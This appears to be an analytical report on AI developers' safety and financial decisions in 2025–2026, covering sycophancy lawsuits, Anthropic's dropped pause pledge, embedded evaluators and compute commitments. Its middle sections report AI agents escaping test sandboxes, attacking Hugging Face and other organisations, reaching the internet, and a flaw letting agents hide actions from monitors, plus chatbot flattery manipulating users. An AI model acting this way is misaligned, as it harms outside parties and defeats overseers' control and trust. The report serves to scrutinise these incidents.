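Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of falsely claiming that its products were safe. The states also allege that OpenAI used flattery and imitations of human emotion to manipulate people into using ChatGPT more and depending on it. That would make sycophancy a deliberate commercial choice. OpenAI describes the flattery in the April update as accidental, and its withdrawal of HH is hard to reconcile with a plan to flatter people as much as possible. Its decision to keep GG fits the states' claim better, although the reported reason was the model's technical ability.

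The court rulings reported so far have been about procedure, not whether OpenAI did anything wrong. According to the Daily Journal, one federal judge refused to pause a wrongful-death case while the California cases proceed. The claims also vary in strength. One man alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him, but prosecutors had already dropped the criminal case against her for lack of evidence.

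The best-known deaths were not the result of the withdrawn update either. Raine began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025, a month before the update. Bowen Wan, an engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026, more than nine months after OpenAI withdrew it. Her parents allege that GPT-4o drew up a 25-day plan for her to stop taking her medication and advised her not to tell her doctor. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* notes that the allegations are unproven and that OpenAI had not yet answered them in court. If the suits succeed, they will mostly concern the long period when GPT-4o was available, rather than the three days in April when the update was live.

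The lawsuits affect who bears the loss. Users and their families suffer the harm first, and OpenAI's shareholders pay only if the company loses in court or settles. There is a rough precedent in social media, where a Californian jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a child. In June 2026 the judge upheld the verdict because there was substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed her, regardless of the content she saw. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* cautions that Meta expects to win on appeal and that courts may treat chatbots differently.

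### Which harms would surface slowly

HH's flattery was easy to detect because users could see it and dislike it. Harm takes longer to detect when the user is grateful for the answer that causes it. Someone whose delusion ChatGPT has confirmed may give it a thumbs-up and return the next day, which would improve the deployment metrics. So may someone who neglects friends for a chatbot, or who follows bad medical advice and feels well for several weeks. Williams and colleagues warned that users may reward an answer whose bad effects appear only later.

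Rare harms are also difficult to detect in an A/B test. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of its users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Many of them might have been ill anyway. If a new version raised the rate by a tenth, to 0.077%, a test with 100,000 people on each version would be expected to find 70 cases with the old version and 77 with the new one, but chance alone would often produce a gap of 12. The test would need about 1.2 million people on each version for the expected gap to be twice the typical chance variation. Among 800 million users, the same increase would mean 56,000 more people with such signs.

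Even a very large test would find this only if someone counted the cases. In the spring of 2025 OpenAI was searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for psychological distress. Gretchen Krueger, a former policy researcher at the company, said that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". She had tested an earlier OpenAI model with questions about suicide and eating disorders, and it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Her account weakens the case that OpenAI made an honest mistake more for the slow harms than for HH, because the company had years to start looking for the slow harms.

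OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction would help with flattery that people tire of. It would do less for people who come to depend on the chatbot, since they may stay satisfied as long as they can use it. GPT-4o's most devoted users were still asking OpenAI to keep it in February 2026.

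## AI release and training decisions under competition, 2025–2026

Users noticed when a ChatGPT update began to flatter them, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. Customers don't give a developer that signal when its technology harms people who never used it. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that market pressure does too little to prevent catastrophic accidents of this kind. He also thinks that frontier developers are in an existential race for market share, and that this race distorts how they divide their research spending. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks and wants insurers to play a larger role, but his argument about markets doesn't depend on insurance being the remedy.

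If he is right, developers should sometimes go ahead with a model they would have held back if no rival had been close behind.

### When a delay is worth its cost

Suppose, using invented figures, that delaying a model to do more safety work would cost its developer $500m in lost business and cut the chance of a serious incident from 3% to 2%. An incident would do $100bn of harm, of which the developer would pay $20bn.

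The delay prevents expected harm of $1bn (1% of $100bn), so it is worthwhile. But it saves the developer only $200m, so a developer that considers only its own money will go ahead without it. This is risk-shifting, because other people bear most of the extra risk.

Competition can change whether a developer chooses to delay. If customers move to a less careful competitor during the delay, that competitor's chance of causing an incident might rise by 0.6 percentage points. The delay would then reduce the total risk by only 0.4 points, which is worth $400m, and even a developer that cared about everyone equally might decide not to delay. If both developers delayed together, neither would lose customers to the other. The cost of delaying might fall to $150m each, and even a selfish developer would wait.

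| | Cost of the delay | Expected saving for the developer | Expected saving for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer delays, rival's risk unchanged | $500m | $200m | $1bn |
| One developer delays, rival's risk rises | $500m | $200m | $400m |
| Both delay (figures for each) | $150m | $200m | $1bn |

Developers who refuse to slow down unless others do often argue that the risk would move to a rival. In this example, the argument works only if more than half of the risk that the delay removes reappears elsewhere. Nobody can measure that share precisely, and a developer that wants to go ahead has a reason to estimate it too high.

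### Shorter tests and conditional safeguards

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had begun giving staff and outside groups only days to test new models for dangerous abilities, down from months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient. That could be true, but some dangers take time to find, and a developer that needs to release a model next week has little reason to look for them.

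The same month, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling severe risks. The new version allowed the company to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, to announce the decision, and to remain more careful than the rival. Even with those conditions, such a clause lets the least careful developer influence everyone else's standards.

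Other industries offer some evidence of how commercial pressure weakens safety work. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes how business pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities for a new subsystem on its 737 MAX-8 aircraft. Boeing told regulators that the subsystem's record on a military tanker was sufficient evidence, but did not tell pilots about important differences between the two versions. Several fatal accidents followed. Kroll and colleagues argue that managers tend to neglect safety work because it seems to add cost and delay. They see the technology industry as permanently rushed in the same way. The paper draws lessons from past disasters and does not measure how much safety work AI developers cut.

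### Anthropic's dropped pledge

The clearest evidence that competition changed a safety rule comes from Anthropic, because the company itself gave competition as a reason for the change. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place in time.

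Anthropic removed this pledge in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026. The company will no longer pause if it believes that it does not lead its competitors, according to City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI*. The new policy relies instead on a safety roadmap, risk reports and outside review.

Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation for the change. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive who saw no sense in promises by a single company "if competitors are blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change, thought the specific commitments had been a mistake from the start and preferred to set goals.

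This is the argument that a delay by one company only moves the risk to another. It could be correct, especially if Anthropic's rivals are less careful, but Anthropic itself judges how far behind it is and how careful the others are. Removing the pledge also has a drawback. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits Anthropic for announcing the change openly but says that people had relied on its promises. Breaking them, he argues, makes it harder for developers and governments to trust one another later. That trust matters because developers can slow down together only if each believes the others will do so.

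Silicon Valley Bank also loosened its rules when they became inconvenient, but it did so internally, while Anthropic told the public. Outsiders cannot tell how close Anthropic was to having to pause. If it was training a model that would soon need safeguards it could not supply, the change looks much like the bank's new assumptions about deposits. A sincere change of mind is more plausible if no model was near that point. Anthropic revised the policy four more times by 8 July, so outsiders should probably not treat any single version as a firm limit on what it will do.

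### Agents that escaped from tests

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' ability to attack computer systems. It ran them as agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, in an environment that should have been cut off from the internet. Hundreds of agents got out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack lasted more than two days, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026).

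METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, which OpenAI had not asked for. The attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test was scored.

Anthropic had similar trouble. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during misconfigured tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. METR is investigating those incidents too, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In September, another OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

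The companies have mostly described these incidents as technical failures. OpenAI called the July attack a "warning shot" and said that highly capable agents can now get around controls if the safeguards are inadequate. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" and resulted from a culture that put growth and rapid development before safety (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). The configuration errors alone do not show that anyone was rushing, because careful engineers make them too.

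Whether OpenAI made an honest error depends largely on what it knew before July. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports two claims about this. The first is that the company had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, which shows that it understood the general danger but does not show that it knew its own monitoring was failing. The second is that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had already escaped. If staff saw the signs and carried on, the honest-error explanation fails, as it did for the Washington Mutual executives who received the fraud figures. If nobody saw them, the fault may be that the company was not looking closely enough.

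Bonta also says the attack was one of at least 80 incidents. If OpenAI found most of them before July, they would be strong evidence that it had accepted a known risk. If it found most of them later, while reviewing old records, they would show that its monitoring was poor but not that it ignored warnings.

OpenAI's repairs suggest that it could have found some of the weaknesses earlier. After the September incident, it had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. According to an OpenAI statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training within eleven days. A check that quick would have taken little effort compared with the trouble it might have prevented.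 UBS could likewise have added up its subprime holdings at any time. In OpenAI's defence, the agents that found the flaws may have been more capable than any it had in the spring. OpenAI also said it found no easy route to the internet that agents could use without its monitors noticing.

Most of the harm from these incidents fell on people who had no say in the tests. Hugging Face had to deal with the attack, and Bonta alleges that agents also got into government databases containing sensitive health information. The California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) objects that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments, which is a complaint about risk-shifting. OpenAI also lost training time and had to do new security work, but it would have had most of the benefit if the tests had gone well.

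### Whether developers share the same weakness

Several AI companies have had similar accidents, much as many banks lost money in 2007–2009 on the same kinds of securities. OpenAI's spokesman responded to the lawsuit by saying that every major AI lab had identified the same challenge. Rajan observed that fund managers who copy their rivals have a similar excuse. But the fact that everyone made the same mistake is also some evidence that it was hard to avoid, as the losses on AAA securities were for bankers who believed the ratings.

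Outside firms can spread such a mistake. If one contractor sets up tests for several developers, an error in its standard set-up could expose all of them at once. Many banks similarly relied on the same few credit-rating agencies. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations after its incidents, which suggests that it took the risk from outside testing seriously. Developers also share safety reviewers. METR examines both OpenAI and Anthropic, so a danger that its methods miss at one company could easily go unnoticed at the other.

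When many banks sold the same securities in 2008, prices fell and each bank's sales increased the others' losses. AI developers differ from banks in this respect, because an escape at OpenAI does not make one at Anthropic more likely, and may well prevent one by prompting Anthropic to check its own tests. Developers do share a reputation, though, and Trout warns that a disaster like the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant would hurt the whole AI industry. Each company therefore has a reason to want its rivals to be careful, but it may also hope that they will do the expensive safety work for it.

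### Pauses and a shelved model

By the end of September, OpenAI and Anthropic had both slowed some of their work. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety a month after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the pause in training models for release lasted two weeks, and that it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote that month that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

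In late September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release to the public in October. According to Reuters' account of the story, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

| Decision in 2026 | What had happened first | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused training for release, August | Its agents attacked Hugging Face | Paused for two weeks; largest run started later, on 28 August |
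| Anthropic paused riskier training, August | Its models broke into three organisations | Paused for several weeks |
| OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, September | A research model reached the internet | Resumed on 1 October |
| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, September | The model did poorly in internal tests | OpenAI dropped the October release |

All three pauses came after something had gone wrong, so they don't show that the companies would have slowed down because of a warning alone. They do show that the companies could withstand stopping for a while. OpenAI's September pause lasted about 3% of the year. If the company could bear a pause that short in September, it probably could have done so in June, although its managers may not have seen a reason for one then.

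Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of restraint, because OpenAI acted on its own test results before the public could use the model, when it could have released it anyway. But by then the company was under investigation and had just had another escape, so a release that went wrong would have done it far more harm than usual. It also had other models to sell. It had begun to release the earlier GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than a week after it restarted its largest training run, and later gave some customers GPT-6 Cyber, a model that had found 81 new flaws in the Firefox browser. The cost of shelving the newer model depends on how much business OpenAI expected to lose, which it has not published.

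### Calls for everyone to slow down

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He called for slower development, with outside evaluators working inside the companies, cooperation between developers and agreements between countries. The essay came after researchers had left Anthropic and voiced concern about existential threats from AI, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Employees of frontier developers also called for a slower pace in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*.

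The essay is consistent with Anthropic's decision in February to drop its pledge, even though it first looks like a reversal. A company that thinks it would only lose ground by slowing down alone, but would benefit if everyone slowed down, should refuse to promise a pause by itself and ask for a joint one. Anthropic did roughly this. Its only unilateral commitment was to the outside evaluators, and it launched a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, ten days after the essay appeared.

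This pattern does not prove good intentions, because a company near the front keeps its lead if everyone else slows down too. The employees' letter is in some ways more convincing, because people who criticise their own industry may harm their careers. But the companies give up nothing unless they act on the letter.

In November, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), arguing that the size of the risk depends on how developers build and test their models, and proposing principles for legislation. These include compulsory risk assessments, testing and audits, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). The most ambitious is a speed limit intended to stop AI systems from improving themselves without human control. A law would reduce the business that careful companies lose to careless ones, at least within the country that passes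 it. Anthropic also plans to produce a framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). As of early December, Amodei's main proposals for a coordinated slowdown had not been adopted.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

The promise of outside evaluators did lead to action. These "embedded evaluators" work inside the company and see how it trains and uses its models, whereas earlier evaluators often tested only a finished model shortly before release. As Apollo Research points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), such late tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo hoped to become an embedded evaluator itself, but its argument is hard to dispute.

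On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started to give a team from METR access similar to an employee's. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company said that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments, and that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess. Another of Anthropic's evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, is less independent, because Anthropic pays for its work and already runs a joint business with it. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody who has other significant business with a developer should evaluate that developer.

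Altman had promised in September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. On 16 November, the day California sued, the company announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI had said in October that it was finalising contracts, so the lawsuit did not cause the agreements. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will examine the alignment and monitoring of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also sets out rules for handling conflicts of interest and settling disputes.

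Six Apollo Research staff will spend four months inside OpenAI, looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them. They may publicly explain what limits they worked under, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). But OpenAI chooses which employees they can talk to. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI can withhold information for security or intellectual property reasons, though not merely because it is embarrassing, and can limit how much evidence Apollo publishes to support its conclusions. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) concludes that OpenAI picked credible evaluators but fell short of Altman's promise to give them the same access as an employee.

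The evidence from banks gives some reason to care about these details. An evaluator who depends on a developer for access, and sometimes for money, is in a position like that of a bank's risk officer who reports to the chief executive. Aebi and his co-authors linked that reporting arrangement to worse results for banks in the crisis.

The first independent findings came on 22 October, when METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. They had found these in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this. OpenAI deserves credit for letting them investigate and publish. But if it learned of the weaknesses before July, they would also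 count as a warning.

### What only internal records could show

California's investigation may eventually reveal more. The state opened it in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In its complaint, the state says OpenAI responded mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Attorney General Bonta's office and points to the technical and independent reports it has published. No court has tested the state's claims.

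The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. Giving up profits would weaken the incentive to take such risks, because the company could no longer keep the gains while others suffered the harm. But the court would have to work out how much OpenAI earned by testing less carefully, which may be difficult when the models were experimental.

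To tell whether haste caused the July attack, an investigator would need to know who approved the test environment, whether anyone asked for more time, and what the managers thought they would lose by delaying. For Anthropic, the most useful record would be its private estimate, in February 2026, of when its old policy would next have required a pause. Published reports seldom include this information, because companies usually write them after they know how the decision turned out.

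Employees could supply some of this information, but they may be afraid to. In October OpenAI fired three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes his account, and outsiders cannot tell who is right. The Senate's inquiry into Washington Mutual made the bank's internal warnings public only after the bank had failed.

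## Buying computing power on forecast growth

Even without an accident, an AI developer could get into serious financial trouble if its customers spend less than it expected. Data centres take years to build, so developers order computing power long before they know how much they will need, and often have to pay for it whether or not they use it. A bank that expands its mortgage lending in a housing boom takes a similar risk. Both decisions look wise while growth continues, but recent growth gives little idea of when it will stop.

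### What Anthropic and OpenAI earn and owe

Much better figures became available in late 2026, because Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time. It published its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October and amended it twice in early November. Its shares began trading on 19 November. Outlook India's *Anthropic’s IPO Reality Check* (2026) reports that OpenAI filed its own papers confidentially in June, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports that it hopes to go public in 2027. Anthropic is legally liable for false statements in its prospectus. Most of OpenAI's figures come from leaks and private presentations to investors, so they deserve less trust.

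Most of the Anthropic figures in the table come from *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) and *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026). The OpenAI figures come from PYMNTS and *OpenAI revoit ses chiffres à la hausse* (Tom's Hardware, 2026), which is also the source for Anthropic's cash flow.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
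|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $16.96bn | about $10bn |
| Operating loss, July to September 2026 | $567m | $10.9bn |
| Cash flow | about +$2.6bn from operations in the quarter | −$45bn expected for all of 2026 |
| Cash reserves at the end of September | $131.8bn | over $100bn |
| Commitments, nearly all for computing | $900.9bn | no recent total |
| Status of the figures | mostly company-stated, unaudited | leaked or from investor presentations, unaudited |

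Anthropic's latest audited accounts cover 2025, when its revenue was $4.59bn, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026). Its revenue in a single quarter has since reached nearly four times that amount. It also reported a net loss of $104bn for the first nine months of 2026, but it paid out no cash for most of that. Amazon held notes that it could exchange for Anthropic shares, and Anthropic had to record a loss as the notes became more valuable.

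OpenAI's figures are less certain. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, reports that the Financial Times put the company's operating loss for the quarter at $13.5bn instead of $10.9bn. In October, OpenAI put its annualised revenue (a year's revenue at the current pace) at about $50bn. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, notes that this was $20bn less than it had told investors a month earlier. The $50bn figure looks more realistic, because OpenAI expects revenue of $13bn in the last quarter of 2026, or $52bn a year.

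OpenAI expects to use $45bn of cash in 2026, compared with $8bn in 2025 and an original plan of $25bn. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that the company expects to use another $40bn in 2027. It expects revenue to triple to $105bn that year, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026).

To reach $105bn, revenue would have to grow by about 30% in every quarter of 2027, the rate OpenAI expects for the last quarter of 2026. With growth of 15% a quarter, revenue for the year would be about $75bn. If costs stayed the same, OpenAI would then use roughly $70bn of cash in 2027, most of its reserves.

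The best-known figures for OpenAI's commitments are old. In November 2025, Altman put the commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Early in 2026, news reports said OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600bn in computing spending by 2030. The two figures cover different periods, so the difference between them does not show that the company had cancelled anything.

Anthropic has until 2045 to pay its total of $900.9bn, which makes the figure less alarming. But it owes $70.7bn in the year to September 2027, slightly more than a year's revenue at its latest quarterly pace ($67.8bn). It expects to incur $451.6bn before the end of 2030. If that includes the first year's $70.7bn, the rest averages about $117bn a year. The total excludes a further $150bn to $175bn of possible payments, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026).

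Anthropic cannot easily cancel most of these commitments. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cites a Reuters report that about 80% of an earlier, smaller total was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. At the end of June, Anthropic's customers had committed to about $10.8bn of future purchases, roughly 1% of what Anthropic has promised its suppliers. Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026) points out that many customers can reduce their usage or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic acknowledges the problem in its prospectus: "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly".

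The largest technology companies are spending heavily too. After the first quarter, the Financial Times put the capital spending that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned for 2026 at about $725bn, 77% more than in 2025. Amazon and Alphabet have since raised their plans. Their profitable older businesses can pay for much of the four companies' spending, but Meta has still sought to raise up to $95bn by selling shares, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026).

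### Ordering capacity two years ahead

In this invented example, a developer has revenue of $50bn a year and must now order the capacity it will use in two years. It takes $75 of capacity to serve $100 of revenue, and the developer has no other costs. A large order costs $150bn a year and can serve $200bn of revenue. A small order costs $80bn a year and can serve $106.7bn, so the developer has to turn away customers beyond that.

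| Revenue growth | Revenue after two years | Result of the large order | Result of the small order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times a year | $200bn | +$50bn | +$26.7bn |
| 1.5 times a year | $112.5bn | −$37.5bn | +$26.7bn |
| 1.2 times a year | $72bn | −$78bn | −$8bn |
| Expected result at odds of 90/5/5 | | +$39.2bn | +$24.9bn |
| Expected result at odds of 60/25/15 | | +$8.9bn | +$21.5bn |

The large order pays off only if revenue quadruples in two years. If revenue doubles instead, the developer loses money, even though that would be excellent growth for most companies.

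Whether an order is rational when it is placed depends on the forecast. A developer that is 90% confident of the fastest growth should place the large order, but one that is only 60% confident should place the small one. If the two slower cases are equally likely, the large order is the better choice once the chance of the fastest growth exceeds about 74%. Two honest managers could easily estimate that chance at 70% and 80%, and so order very different amounts.

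The choice also depends on how much of its own money the developer could lose. Suppose the odds are 60/25/15 and limited liability caps shareholders' losses at $20bn. Shareholders then expect to gain $22bn from the large order and $21.5bn from the small one. Lenders and suppliers expect to lose $13.1bn on the large order, so it is still much worse for all parties combined. A developer with small reserves could therefore have a reason to order too much even if it forecast growth honestly.

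Anthropic is not in that position now, because its shareholders have a great deal to lose from a bad order for computing power. It expected to receive about $79.4bn from its public share sale, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, and sold another $26bn of shares privately. With the reserves it held in September, that makes about $237bn, more than three times what it owes within a year.

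### Does demand justify the orders?

So far, Anthropic has had more trouble from ordering too little computing power than from ordering too much. Amodei said in May 2026 that the company had planned capacity for tenfold annual growth but had grown at an annualized rate of about eightyfold in the first quarter. Anthropic wrote in its prospectus, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), that it has consistently had more demand than it could serve.

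Because of the shortage, Anthropic spent $5.0bn between July and September on computing power under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than comparable capacity ordered years ahead. Rijo reports that this spending and a $2.0bn charge for matching donations were the main reasons the company made an operating loss that quarter, after a profit in the previous one. The worked example leaves out the option of renting more at short notice. That option would make the small order safer, but less profitable than if the extra capacity had been ordered in advance.

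Anthropic's existing business is also healthy. Its revenue for each dollar spent on computing rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. In the first nine months of 2026, its computing and infrastructure costs rose by 329% from a year earlier, while its revenue rose by about 1,200% (Financial Express, *Anthropic revised S-1*, 2026). The company had spent only about $10bn of the $141bn it had raised from investors (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026).

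But growth this fast is hard to extrapolate. Anthropic's revenue grew 2.4-fold from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, a pace that would multiply it by about 36 over a year. In the next quarter it grew by 47%, a pace that would multiply it by less than five. A forecaster who used the second-quarter growth rate would therefore expect an annual multiple almost eight times as large as one who used the third-quarter rate. Neither would have a strong reason for the choice, since revenue in the third quarter was twelve times what it had been a year earlier, which falls between the two forecasts.

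The reason for the slowdown matters more than its size. Slower growth is a very good reason to order less computing power if customers were losing interest, but not if Anthropic ran out of computing power. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown to unpopular models and a strong rival, mentions claims that demand dips in the third quarter, and expects growth to recover. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) raises the possibility that demand for Anthropic's products is nearing saturation. The company could then struggle to meet its commitments, whereas it could pay for them easily if growth continues.

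Evidence from the wider market is mixed. A headline in The Information in late 2026 reported unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates, which seems inconsistent with a general shortage. Developers may still be short of the newest chips while older ones go unused. Falling rates would also reduce what a developer with too much capacity could earn by renting it out.

In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei explained how a small mistake in timing could ruin a developer. He considered what would happen if Anthropic bought $1 trillion a year of computing power for the end of 2027, on the assumption that revenue would keep growing tenfold. He said that nothing could save the company from bankruptcy if revenue then came to $800bn, or if the growth came a year late. He said that he could not place such an order, even though part of him wondered whether the growth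 would continue.

This is evidence that Anthropic did not simply assume past growth would continue when it placed its orders, at least at that time. Amodei saw the danger and described it in public, which few bank chief executives did before 2007. But the company has signed much more since then, including agreements with SpaceX worth up to $120.5bn through 2029, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* (2026). His caution in February doesn't show whether the later orders were equally careful. The best evidence would be the range of forecasts Anthropic considered before it signed, and how it would have paid if growth had matched the lowest one.

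Forecasts also help developers raise money, so managers have a reason to prefer optimistic ones. OpenAI, which has been using up cash faster than planned, first sought $30bn at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, then reduced this to $20bn at $1.25 trillion, and had raised about $15bn when the Financial Times reported on the round. As in Stein's model, a company that must soon sell new shares would find it costly to admit that growth was slowing.

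### Debt and official warnings

Shareholders would lose money first if demand fell short. They now include the investors who bought $81.3bn of shares in Anthropic's listing, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). How far losses would spread beyond them depends largely on how much of the investment is paid for with debt.

In October 2025, the International Monetary Fund's chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, compared the AI boom to the dot-com boom of the 1990s and accepted that it might end the same way. But he thought a crash was unlikely to cause a wider financial crisis, because companies had not relied much on borrowing and shareholders would bear most of the loss.

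The Bank of England was more worried. Its Financial Policy Committee warned the same month that the share prices of AI-focused companies looked stretched and that the risk of a sharp fall had grown. In December it cited estimates that spending on AI infrastructure could exceed $5 trillion over five years, with about half coming from outside the technology companies, mostly as debt. In January 2026 the IMF warned that disappointment about AI could reduce investment and cause an abrupt market fall that spreads beyond technology companies.

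AI investment has since come to rely more on borrowing. By the time Anthropic filed its prospectus, technology shares had fallen worldwide because of unease about the "debt-fueled AI investment boom", and borrowing costs had risen. Gourinchas's reassurance is therefore weaker now than when he gave it.

Much of this debt belongs to companies other than the developers. Typically, a separate company borrows money, builds a data centre and leases it to a developer, whose rent repays the lenders. An investment firm may also own the chips, as in SpaceX's $40bn deal with Apollo to lease chips and servers. The developer avoids borrowing the money itself, but the lenders still depend on its rent. If it stops paying, they need another tenant.

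If a developer had only lost its customers to a rival, it would easily find another company to take its unused computing capacity, because the rival would need more. This would be much harder if demand fell across the industry. Washington Mutual's borrowers faced the same problem once house prices fell.

### Suppliers, electricity customers and the public

Some companies that make chips or sell computing power also invest in AI developers. AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought the $26bn of shares that Anthropic sold privately, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). UA.News lists further financing that suppliers might provide, including $42bn from Broadcom and $20bn from Google.

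Suppose a chipmaker invests $10bn in a developer, which spends the money on chips that cost $4bn to make. The chipmaker reports $10bn of sales and a $6bn profit, and owns shares that it values at $10bn. If the developer fails, the shares are worthless and the chipmaker has lost the $4bn it spent making the chips. Until then, its accounts show strong demand, even though the chipmaker itself provided the money for the purchases. UBS's mortgage desk similarly benefited from recording profits on the first day of a deal.

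There are also good reasons for such investments. A chipmaker knows more than most investors about how quickly developers are using its products, and a developer may want a supplier with a reason to deliver on time. The $26bn would cover less than 3% of Anthropic's purchase commitments, and the company raised three times as much from the public the next day. Suppliers' investments make it easier for Anthropic to place large orders, but it would be wrong to conclude that suppliers are creating the demand for its products.

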